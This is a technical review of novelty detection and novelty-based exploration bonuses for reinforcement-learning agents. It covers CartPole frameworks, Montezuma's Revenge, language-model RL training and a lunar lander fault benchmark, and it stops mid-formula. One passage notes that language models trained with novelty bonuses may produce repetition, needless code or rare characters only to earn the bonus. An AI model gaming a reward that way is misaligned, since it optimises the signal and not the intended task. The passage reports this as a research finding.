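# Novelty detection and novelty difficulty for agents in changing environments

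## What counts as novelty for an agent

An artificial agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve an objective. Developers prepare it for a particular environment by writing down what it needs to know or by training it on data. It tends to work well while that environment stays the same, but environments outside the laboratory often change. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an underwater vehicle designed for coastal water near the surface that enters a region with unfamiliar kelp, strong currents and a volcanic vent where chemical reactions degrade its batteries. The vehicle is then in an open world, an environment whose possible objects, rules and events nobody fully knows beforehand. Novelty is a lasting change in the environment, or a situation in it, that breaks an assumption the agent or its designer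 relied on.

Researchers have not always agreed on what counts as novelty. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz et al., 2021) begins with cases that are hard to classify: a visible change that doesn't affect the agent's task, a harmful change that the agent can't perceive, and a sensor error in an unchanged world. Earlier work on anomalies, unfamiliar data and unknown classes classified such cases inconsistently. Their classification affects what a detector should report and which novelties count as difficult.

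### The cart and the pole

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. For example, in CartPole, a standard exercise in the field, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to balance a pole hinged on top.

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. In Boult and colleagues' version of the cart-pole task, it includes the position and velocity of the cart, the angle and angular velocity of the pole, and a set of physical constants: gravity (9.8), the cart's mass (1.0), the pole's mass per unit of length (0.1), the pole's length (1.0), the force of a push (10) and any steady horizontal force on the cart (normally 0). The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, here only the position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. Every 0.02 seconds the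 agent chooses an action, left or right. The transition dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the current state and action. Here they are the equations of motion. The reward signals success, and is 1 for each step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start until the pole falls or time runs out.

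Boult and colleagues give their agent a simple, close-to-optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions. At each step, the agent simulates one push to the left and one to the right, and takes whichever leaves the pole nearer to upright and at rest. The simulation keeps using the original world's values for gravity, masses and forces. These values are the agent's assumptions, and a change in the physics makes them false.

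### Accidents, drift and lasting change

Suppose that someone knocks the cart once and walks away. The observations look odd for a moment, and afterwards the environment is as before. This is an anomaly. If the person instead switches on a fan that blows on the cart from then on, the change is a novelty, and the step at which the fan starts is a change point, the moment at which one data-generating rule replaces another. Bearings that wear out over thousands of episodes cause gradual drift, which has no single change point. Most novelty research concerns the fan. Langley assumes changes that are sudden, unannounced and reasonably stable, and Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, contrast this with continual learning, where change is typically more gradual and stays within the agent's abilities. (Langley uses "anomaly" more widely, for any mismatch between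 observation and expectation, lasting or not.)

A brief disturbance and a lasting change can look alike to an agent at first. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a three-dimensional version of CartPole with balls bouncing around the arena. A collision with a ball gives readings unlike almost anything in training, and the 3,000 training trials contained only about 50 collisions, too few to model. The detector therefore adds up evidence over many episodes, which helps it distinguish a lasting change from an isolated collision but delays the alarm.

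A related term, out-of-distribution (OOD), means unlikely under the distribution of the agent's training data. If an agent's training episodes all began with the pole near upright, an episode that began with the pole already at 11 degrees would be OOD, although no rule had changed. Novelty can also occur without OOD data, because familiar objects can start to act or interact in new ways. For this reason, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues do not equate novelty with OOD data.

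### World, observation and agent

The 2021 framework separates the world space, the observation space and the agent space. The world space contains the full state, w. A perceptual operator P, which includes the sensors and any processing of their output, turns w into an observation x = P(w) in the observation space. The agent space contains the agent's internal states. A state recognition function takes the observation and the current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action. Boult and colleagues also define an experience tensor, a complete record of the world states the agent has encountered so far. The record is external to the agent, which need not remember any of it.

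Novelty in the world is then a matter of distance from that record. Let D_w(w, w′) be a task-dependent measure of how dissimilar two world states are, and δ_w a threshold. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, with the minimum over all past states w.

This means that even the most similar past state differs from the new one by more than the threshold. An observation novelty meets the same condition with a second function, D_o, and threshold, δ_o, where D_o compares the two states only after they have passed through P. Agent novelty occurs when the recognition function assigns an observation to an internal state reserved for novel input, or cannot assign it to any state. It does not occur when the agent misclassifies a new object as a familiar one.

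The 2021 paper provides no dissimilarity function for the agent space and no method for choosing thresholds. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues add both. They record 64 quantities over the normal trials, among them starting positions, velocities and the errors in the agent's predictions. For each quantity they take the 100 most extreme values and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for the extremes of a sample. The agent's threshold follows from the fit:

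δ_a = μ + σ(−ln(1 − p))^(1/ξ),

where μ, σ and ξ are the location, scale and shape of the curve and p is the required probability, for instance 0.99. The method does not require normal readings to follow a bell curve, which positions in a walled arena, for one, do not.

For the cart, Boult and colleagues measure dissimilarity by placing an agent that is optimal in the old world into the new one. At each state the agent meets there, they compute where its chosen push would have led under the old physics and where it leads under the new, square the difference between the two observed results, and average over the run. This average is the expected error of the old agent's predictions, and it is zero whenever the physics is the same. They reject plain distance between states because it depends on the choice of units and would count the same cart with a different starting angle as a new world.

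### Three changes to the cart

An agent cannot tell from prediction error alone whether a change matters. If the cart and pole are treated roughly as one mass of 1.1, a push of 10 for 0.02 seconds changes their speed by about 0.18. If the push grows to 12, the change is 0.22, and the agent's prediction is off by 0.036. If the push stays at 10 but a steady force of 2 acts to the right, a push to the right changes the speed by 0.22 and a push to the left by 0.15. The prediction is again off by 0.036 in both cases, so the two novelties are about equally dissimilar from the old world. Yet when Boult and colleagues varied the pushing force, their agent balanced the pole as well as before, except when the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole out of range at once. A steady horizontal force did reduce performance, and the reduction grew as the force moved further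 from the value the agent assumed. A steady sideways force alters which way the agent should push, while a stronger push still moves the cart the intended way.

To capture the difference the framework uses regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action available given the same observation:

R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*).

For the cart, ℓ is 1 if the next step takes the pole or the cart out of bounds and 0 otherwise. An agent can safely ignore a novelty with zero regret, but if regret is positive, it could do better by updating its model. Regret excludes loss that no agent could avoid, so it includes little of the failure that occurs once the horizontal force exceeds the pushing force of 10, when the pole must eventually fall whatever the agent does.

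The combinations of novelty and regret have names in the 2021 paper, and the cart can illustrate the main ones.

- **A change the sensors do not register.** Somewhere out of view is a second cart and pole that never touches the first, and its pole changes. World dissimilarity is positive, observation dissimilarity is zero, and the task does not suffer. This is a *managed imperceptible* novelty.
- **A change that is visible and harmless.** The pushing force rises from 10 to 12. Both dissimilarities are positive and regret is negligible. If the agent raises an alarm the novelty is *unanimous managed*, since world, observation and agent all register it; if it raises none, the novelty is *ignored managed*.
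- **A change that ruins performance.** A steady horizontal force sets in. With an alarm this is *unanimous with regret*, without one simply *ignored*.

The opposite mistake is a *faux* novelty, in which the observation or the agent's response is novel but the world is not. One example is a transmission glitch in the picture of an unchanged scene. If the glitch passes at once, it is also an anomaly.

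### Regret and difficulty

Boult and colleagues define regret separately for the world, the observations and the agent. Only an oracle with access to the true state can compute world regret. An agent's own estimate can be misleading, because the best decision on limited information sometimes turns out badly, and the agent may then register regret where there should be none. They call a novelty a *nuisance* novelty when world regret and observation regret differ significantly. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues discuss the case of repainting the cart. An agent that receives only coordinates can never detect the new colour, so a scoring rule that requires detection penalises it for missing something it cannot observe.

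Boult and colleagues use their framework to predict more difficulty when the world-level and observation-level dissimilarities disagree. The two can disagree when the change involves a variable that the sensors do not record, or when a scene has many possible labels and the examiner has assigned only one, particularly if that label belongs to a small part of the picture. They did not test the prediction in that paper.

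The results of the later three-dimensional experiments are hard to fit on a single scale of difficulty. The evaluators prepared easy, medium and hard versions of each type of novelty by varying how far it departed from the normal world, expecting small departures to be harder to detect. For changes in how the balls act, such as balls that aim at the cart, the opposite happened. The detector needed 15.3 episodes on average to notice the "easy" versions and 4.0 to notice the "hard" ones, while the share of each episode for which the agent kept the pole up fell from 0.63 to 0.32. Detection difficulty, how hard a novelty is to notice, therefore moved in the opposite direction from adaptation difficulty, how hard the task is once the novelty is present. Changes to relations and interactions among the objects barely affected performance, and the detector found them in only 3% and 1% of trials,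 respectively. A change with few consequences may give a detector little evidence, though Boult, Windesheim and colleagues also suspect noise in their own simulator and a poor choice of measurements.

### Novelty as a transformation of the environment

Langley defines novelty in terms of the environment, not the agent's past experience. He describes an environment by four elements and treats novelty as a change to one of them. Spatio-temporal transformations alter the setting, such as when water of uniform viscosity is replaced by water whose viscosity varies from place to place. Structural transformations add, remove or modify kinds of object, such as by introducing a new species. Process transformations affect how things unfold over time, such as when hailstorms begin or a vehicle turns more slowly than before. Constraint transformations change what can happen or what other agents want,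 such as by changing the rules of a race.

According to Langley, an agent that copes with such operations needs one part to perform the task, another to monitor for mismatches, a third to diagnose which piece of its knowledge has failed, and a fourth to repair that piece. He hypothesizes that agents recover more easily from changes to objects and their attributes than from changes to processes. He also expects changes that affect the whole environment to hurt performance more than local ones but allow faster recovery, because every action then yields evidence about what has changed. He says experiments must test these hypotheses and warns that the details of the task matter. For example, a new colour for the landscape may not affect an agent that collects objects.

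A research programme of the US defence agency DARPA later settled on eight types of novelty, called the novelty hierarchy. Holder and colleagues illustrate each type with a change to chess.

| Type | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other actors | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other actors behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
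| Relations | Static relationships among several entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opposing piece also costs the agent a piece |
| Environment | Elements tied to no particular entity | Every third turn all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What other actors are trying to achieve | A win requires capturing one piece of each type |
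| Events | Changes that no actor's move directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The order of the rows is a poor guide to difficulty. Extra columns on the board belong to the first type and would disrupt almost any chess program, while a slower opponent, which belongs to the third, may not affect one at all. The boundaries between types are also less firm than they appear in the table. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) wrote formal tests for all eight types in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* and applied them to an enlarged cart-and-pole world. A pull that distorts the pole's angle every 20 time units counts as an environment novelty, but a pull that acts only on moving carts counts as an event novelty because an agent's pushes help trigger it. They acknowledge that a change has sometimes moved to another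 type when a designer described the environment differently.

### A property of the world or of experience?

For Boult and colleagues, novelty depends on what an agent has encountered so far, whereas Molineaux and colleagues define it as the difference between two environments, regardless of who has visited them. Suppose one cart agent was trained only with a push of 10 and another with pushes anywhere from 5 to 15, and the force then changes to 12. Both agents face the same novelty under Molineaux and colleagues' definition, but the second may face none under Boult and colleagues' definition.

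The argument for the environmental view is that it lets examiners compare different agents. If novelty depends on an agent's experience, two agents face the same novelty only if their histories are identical, so an examiner has no common test for ranking different designs. Molineaux and colleagues grant that a definition based on experience can show how prepared a particular agent is, but argue that it cannot describe challenges across agents that represent the world differently.

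Boult and colleagues object that any theory which generates novelties from defined worlds and a list of transformations is incomplete, because everything it can produce forms a closed world. Molineaux and colleagues stress that their system can generate infinitely many novelties, but this does not answer the objection, since an infinite list can still leave things out. However, a test does not need a complete list, only changes that the agent's designers did not prepare for. A more damaging gap, which Molineaux and colleagues report themselves, is that their language cannot express changes in what an agent can observe, such as the loss of a GPS signal. As a result, it cannot distinguish imperceptible from perceptible novelty.

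Other definitions combine the two. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), DARPA's original call described novelty as situations that violate assumptions about an agent's model of the external world. The paper considers this definition good but very broad. Its example is the Monopoly property Boardwalk turning from blue to lime green, which may or may not have a substantial effect. The change doesn't affect play if colour is only decorative, but if colour still determines which properties form a set, Boardwalk becomes a set by itself. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, is stricter. It defines a novelty as a change to the environment that keeps the objective the same but invalidates an assumption behind a previously successful strategy. It considers a change under which the old behaviour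 still works a weak test of adaptation.

An experimenter needs the environmental description to build a test and repeat it, but the description doesn't by itself establish how difficult the novelty is. Holder and colleagues report that researchers have no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent, as the two cart agents illustrate. Anyone ranking novelties by difficulty therefore has to specify the agent or class of agents to which the ranking applies.

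### Measuring the response

An agent's response to novelty has three parts. Detection is deciding that novelty is present. Characterisation is working out what kind of change has occurred, for example a new horizontal force rather than a longer pole. Adaptation is regaining performance at the task; some papers call it reaction or accommodation. Experimenters usually judge adaptation against a baseline, which is a competent agent with no mechanism for handling novelty.

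Detection delay is the number of steps or episodes between the point when novelty can first be observed and the alarm. Novelty may only become observable well after the change itself. In a grid world from *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a door that used to open with a yellow key now needs a blue one, and an agent has no evidence of this until it tries the door. The false positive rate is the share of normal steps, or of normal trials, on which a detector raises an alarm. Whether it is measured by steps or trials greatly affects the rate.

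Suppose a cart agent goes through ten trials. Each begins with 50 normal episodes of 200 steps, for a total of 100,000 normal steps across the ten trials, and then a fan starts. In two trials, the detector raises one false alarm before the fan starts, so the false positive rate is 20% of trials, or 0.002% of steps. In seven trials, it raises its first alarm 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7 episodes after the fan starts, an average delay of 4 episodes. In the last trial, it never raises an alarm. The detection rate is 70%, because Holder and colleagues count a trial as a detection only if the first alarm comes after the novelty.

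The average delay covers only successful trials, so it can make a bad detector look better than it is. When Boult, Windesheim and colleagues replaced their Weibull curves with bell curves, the average delay for novel balls fell from 3.8 episodes to 2.7. But the bell-curve version raised early alarms in 28% of trials and succeeded in 72%, while the original raised no early alarms and succeeded in every trial.

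Both rates depend on the score at which the detector raises an alarm. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this dependence by measuring the probability that a detector gives a random novel case a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three novel episodes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three normal ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the novel episode scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would catch two of the novel episodes and raise one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.65 would catch the same two with no false alarms. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases, and it doesn't measure whether the alarms come early enough to keep the pole from falling.

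## Novelty as a reward for exploration: Montezuma's Revenge

Many measures of unfamiliarity come from research on exploration, where they are used to reward agents rather than to raise an alarm. A novelty bonus is extra reward that a learning agent receives for reaching states unlike those it has seen. In this research, novelty depends only on the agent's past experience, much as in Boult and colleagues' definition, so a state can be novel even if the environment has not changed. Several groups tested their measures on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which makes it easier to compare what each measure responds to and where it fails.

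### Why random exploration fails

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves a character through rooms, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps and enemies. The first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the character has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. The agent sees the screen, and its reward is the points it scores.

A simple learning agent occasionally tries a random action and repeats whatever earned points. Until it first scores by chance, it has nothing to repeat. In Montezuma's Revenge, random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent leaves the first room once every few million steps, and that rewards can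 be hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. The odds worsen quickly with distance. If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row between two options, random play finds it about once in a million attempts, and if it requires 40, about once in a trillion.

### Counting visits

The simplest measure of familiarity is N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. With a count-based bonus, the agent learns from the sum

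r(s) + β/√N(s),

where r(s) is the game's own reward and β sets the weight of the bonus. The square root comes from statistics: an agent's uncertainty about a state's rewards and consequences shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as visits accumulate.

Suppose that β is 1 and that an agent can enter one of two rooms. The first earns 0.2 points per visit, and the agent has been there 100 times, so its bonus is 0.1 and it is worth 0.3 in total. The second earns nothing, but the agent has been there only 4 times, so its bonus is 0.5 and the agent prefers it. After eight more visits, each a chance to find a way onward, the second room's bonus has fallen to 0.29 and the agent goes back to the first.

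This method fails in video games because the exact same screen rarely appears twice. If an enemy stands one pixel further left, the screen is a new state with a count of zero, so almost every state earns the same bonus.

### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to count states that resemble each other. They use a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible screen on the basis of the screens so far. Let ρ be the model's probability for a screen just before it trains on that screen, and ρ′ its probability immediately after one update. If the model worked by counting, it would have seen the screen N̂ times out of n̂, and one more sighting would add 1 to both numbers:

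ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If a screen has appeared 2 times in 100, the update raises its probability from ρ = 0.02 to ρ′ = 3/101, or about 0.0297, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 2. If the update had raised the probability only to 0.0202, the pseudo-count would be about 98. A large increase means the model still had much to learn from the screen, so the pseudo-count is low.

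For Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues shrank each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels. Their model predicts each pixel from its neighbours and multiplies the resulting probabilities, so a screen the agent has never seen can still have a pseudo-count above zero if its parts are familiar. They checked the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, and it stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken occupied far more often. Both were only a fraction of the true counts, so pseudo-counts are better for ranking states by familiarity than for estimating how often the agent has visited them. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the theory also requires the density model to learn more and more slowly over time.

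In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent received a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an unfamiliar screen and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1. After 50 million frames it had visited 15 rooms, while the same agent without a bonus had visited two. Its average score was 2,461 points by then and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Scores were lower when the bonus was used with a different learning algorithm, A3C, averaging 1,127 after 200 million frames, and only 142.5 when the loss of a life ended the episode.

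### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues do without a density model. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks that both turn a screen into a list of numbers. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent meets. The bonus for a screen x is the squared error

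‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. If the target's output is (0.4, −1.2) and the predictor's is (0.1, −0.8), the error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. After more training on similar screens the predictor might produce (0.38, −1.15), and the error would fall to about 0.003. The target's numbers mean nothing in themselves; they only provide something to learn.

A good enough predictor could in principle match the target on every input, and the agent would then get no reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so the predictor did not generalise far enough under ordinary training to erase the novelty signal.

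In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that received only the RND bonus, and no points, consistently found more than half the rooms. One run found 21. Agents that also received points averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for human players, and the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. One run visited all 24, completed the first level once and scored 17,500. Agents usually fail to finish the level because they run out of keys. There are four keys and six doors, any key opens any door once, and the last two doors block the final room. An agent therefore has to leave two easier doors shut and forgo the points for opening them. Agents learn this only by chance, because the RND bonus gives too much weight to the immediate consequences of an action and too little to the distant ones.

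### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

Once a state is familiar, these bonuses no longer encourage the agent to return to it, even if it leads somewhere unexplored. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, address this with two measures. Episodic novelty compares the current state with a memory that the agent empties at the start of every episode. The result is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of similar states in that memory. Lifetime novelty is an RND error, rescaled as

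α = 1 + (error − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the error. The bonus is

episodic novelty × min(max(α, 1), 5).

A doorway the agent has passed in thousands of earlier episodes has an α near or below 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the agent still earns the full episodic bonus on its first visit there in a new episode. The bonus for a room with an α of 3 is three times as large. Since this bonus never disappears, the agent learns 32 policies at once, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3, and experimenters score the policy with a weight of 0.

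| Experiment | Bonus | Frames of play | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellemare and colleagues | Pseudo-count | 100 million | 3,439 |
| Burda and colleagues | None | About 2 billion | 2,497 |
| | Error in predicting the next screen | About 2 billion | 400 |
| | RND | About 2 billion | 8,152 |
| Badia and colleagues | None | 35 billion | 2,300 |
| | RND | 35 billion | 10,400 |
| | Episodic only, one policy | 35 billion | 3,000 |
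| | Episodic and lifetime, one policy | 35 billion | 8,700 |
| | Episodic and lifetime, 32 policies | 35 billion | 10,400 |

The experiments differ so much in learning algorithm and amount of play that only comparisons within a single experiment are very informative about the bonus. In Badia and colleagues' experiment, the combined measure did no better than RND alone on Montezuma's Revenge. It did do better on Pitfall!, another game with rare rewards, where it averaged 8,400 points and RND scored slightly below zero. Lifetime novelty seemed to hurt performance there. The single-policy agent averaged 15,200 points without it and 9,400 with it, although the scores came from three runs and varied widely.

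Two other methods, Agent57 and Go-Explore, changed the rest of the agent more than the measure of novelty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes Agent57 as building on *Never Give Up* by adding a controller that selects among exploratory and exploitative policies during training. It describes the older Go-Explore as storing interesting states, returning to one of them and exploring at random from there. Once Go-Explore has a solution, it trains a more robust policy to imitate it. The method assumes that the agent can reliably return to a stored state, as an emulator allows.

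### The noisy-television problem

If one room of the game contained a television showing random static, an agent rewarded for its error in predicting the next observation could earn reward indefinitely by watching it, because no amount of experience makes static predictable. The bonus rewards both ignorance that experience can remove and randomness that it can't, so, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it need not fade as the agent becomes familiar with its environment.

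Burda and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge, which has no television. They ran the game with sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one. For comparison with RND, they built an agent that differed only in its bonus, which was its error in predicting features of the next screen. This agent ended up moving back and forth across the boundary between two rooms, where it could not predict whether its next step would take it through. It averaged 400 points, fewer than an agent with no bonus.

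Count-based bonuses can also fail. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display permanently off, or it can play with the display, which responds to buttons with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the display's rule, so it learns nothing by playing. Viteri and colleagues proved that, over any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises a certain pseudo-count bonus skips the inspection. If each observation earns 1/√N, a hundred repeats of one observation earn about 18.6, while a hundred observations spread evenly over four kinds earn about 34.6. The proof covers only policies that are optimal for the bonus,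 which an agent in training might not find. The bonus in this example also fades eventually, because the machine can show only four observations. With static that has millions of patterns, a bonus based on exact counts would stay high, because almost every observation would be new.

RND removes one source of the problem, randomness in what happens next, because its target network always gives the same output for the same screen. Randomness in the screen itself can still add to the error. Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze of 21 by 21 squares whose wall segments changed colour at random on every step. The RND agent learned not to touch the walls, which would have ended the episode, but then had little reason to go anywhere because stepping back and forth between two squares produced new colours each time.

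Their own agent explored the maze branch by branch. Its episodic memory stores the output of a network trained to infer, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. Wall colours do not help with that task, so the network tends to discard them. When Badia and colleagues replaced it with an untrained network, the agent oscillated like the RND agent. The learned representation, rather than the episodic memory, had therefore protected the agent from distraction by the colours. This protection is incomplete because the network filters out only what the agent's actions do not affect. It would not filter out a television that changes channel when the agent presses a button, because the screen would show evidence of the action. Viteri and colleagues found a related failure in empowerment, a reward for influence over future observations, which also favours the responsive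 display over the inspection.

Another remedy is to reward learning progress, the amount by which an agent's predictions improve. An agent watching static gets no reward because its predictions don't improve. Burda and colleagues thought such measures required too much computation to use at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new measure of learning progress but still describes exploration amid this kind of noise as an open problem.

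### Novelty bonuses for language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Training can't reinforce a solution that the model never writes, so rare rewards make learning difficult here too. Counting is also awkward here. *CDE* (2025) tried sorting solutions into bins by a numerical summary of their text and counting the solutions in each bin, but reports that the summaries did not separate different lines of reasoning well enough.

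Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimate the count with coin flips. Each time a state occurs, meaning a position in the text together with everything before it, they draw 20 random values of +1 or −1 and train a network to predict them from the language model's internal representation of that state. Because the values are random, the network's best prediction for each is its average over all visits. The square of that average is 1 after one visit, and its expected value after N visits is 1/N. The mean squared output therefore estimates 1/N, and its square root gives the same kind of bonus as a visit count. Only solutions with an above-average bonus for their problem receive any bonus, and a cap keeps it from outweighing correctness.

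They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 17,000 mathematics problems with two standard algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. The bonus raised the average share of correct answers over six benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO. It had a less consistent effect on the share of problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts, which is closer to a measure of exploration. With GRPO, that share rose from 50% to 60% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so the gain was three problems. The share fell slightly on three of the other five benchmarks. In a separate test on database queries of an unfamiliar kind, a Llama model solved 94.6% of problems within 16 attempts before any reinforcement learning and 82.9% after GRPO. With the bonus, it solved 85.6% after GRPO, so the bonus recovered only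 a small part of the variety that training had removed.

The television problem also arises with language models. Zhang and colleagues had to filter out repetition, needless blocks of code and rare characters, which a model might produce only because they earn the bonus. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) used an RND bonus and found that training became unstable when they rewarded unfamiliar solutions regardless of correctness. They therefore restrict the bonus to correct answers, as does *ExTra* (2026). Even then, adding the bonus directly to the reward made a model's solutions more varied but made the model slightly worse at mathematics and lowered its scores on tests of general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum instead give the bonus to a separate explorer model. They train the final model on a filtered selection of at most 500 of the explorer's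 correct solutions per round, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Models trained this way outperformed models trained by DAPO for four times as many steps. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it is still an open question whether either kind of measure reliably identifies meaningful novelty in a chain of reasoning.

### Why a bonus is not yet a detector

Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over the first episode in which their agent picked up a torch. The bonus rose sharply at the torch, and it also rose when the character lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle. The rules of the game stayed the same throughout. A high bonus shows that a situation is rare in the agent's experience, and an agent often meets such situations in a large world, even if the world doesn't change.

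Pseudo-counts and RND can also miss a real change. Suppose that, after a billion frames of play, keys stop opening doors. The character stands at a closed door with a key, a screen that the agent has seen many times just before a door opened. The pseudo-count is high and the RND error is low, because both depend only on the current screen and not on what should follow it. The error in predicting the next screen would reveal the change, since the model predicts an open door. However, this error was the least successful bonus in Burda and colleagues' experiment, and it is difficult to use as an alarm because it was also high at the boundary between two rooms, where nothing had changed. A detector has to account for how much error is normal in a given situation.

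None of these methods sets a threshold at which unfamiliarity triggers an alarm, as the fault detectors for a simulated lunar lander do. An exploring agent doesn't need one, because it only has to prefer some states to others. Badia and colleagues' α measures how far an error is above the mean, with a value of 4 meaning three standard deviations. But the mean and standard deviation keep changing, and they come from an agent that seeks out high errors, so they don't provide a baseline of normal operation for an alarm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reuses the RND error to recognise out-of-distribution responses from a language model and steer away from them. It reports good results but acknowledges a dispute over how well the method works elsewhere. Even a reliable signal of this kind would not detect that the keys had stopped opening doors, because the agent has seen shut doors before.

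The fading bonus also causes a problem after a real change. If a new enemy enters the game, the predictor trains on each screen that contains it, and its error falls at the same rate whether the agent has learned to avoid the enemy or dies every time they meet.

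## Detecting injected faults in a lunar lander simulation

A novelty bonus only has to rank states by unfamiliarity, but a detector also has to decide when a score is high enough to raise an alarm, which requires knowing how much the score varies in normal operation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on faults that begin partway through a simulated moon landing. It calls the faults anomalies, but they are novelties in the stricter sense, because each one lasts until the end of the episode and breaks an assumption behind the agent's training.

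### One lander and nine faults

In LunarLander-v3, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, the agent must land a small craft. At each step it receives eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. It can fire the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy for 210,000 steps, until it landed reliably, and then froze it. They fitted every detector to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights per fault. A flight lasts up to 500 steps and the fault begins at step 166, so there are at most 334 steps to detect it.

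Five of the faults affect only the observations. They add random noise to the readings, set readings to zero at random, shuffle some readings in time, replace each observation with one from up to 10 steps earlier, or shift all the readings abruptly to a new range (a regime switch). Mittag and colleagues record a complete normal flight and then apply these faults to the recording.

The other four affect the craft itself. A stuck actuator sometimes repeats an earlier engine command instead of the policy's new one. Dynamics scaling multiplies every change in the craft's state by a constant, so the craft moves and turns further on each step. Gradual drift raises that multiplier over 200 steps. Action-conditioned dynamics applies the multiplier only on steps when the policy commands the main engine.

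Editing a recording cannot reproduce these four faults. If the policy commands the main engine but the actuator is stuck on the left one, an experimenter could change the recorded action from "main" to "left", but the recorded positions would still be those of a craft slowed by its main engine. A craft with this fault would start to tilt, the policy would react, and every later state would be different. Mittag and colleagues therefore apply these faults during a live flight.

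Editing recordings has a drawback even for sensor faults. Only the detector receives the corrupted readings, so the fault doesn't affect how the policy flies the craft. A broken sensor on a real craft would usually give the policy wrong readings too. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) corrupted the observations before the policy received them, so their sensor faults could also change the agent's behaviour.

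### How the detectors score a step

Every detector gives each step a score, and a higher score means stronger evidence of a fault. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation x is from the average normal observation μ:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ).

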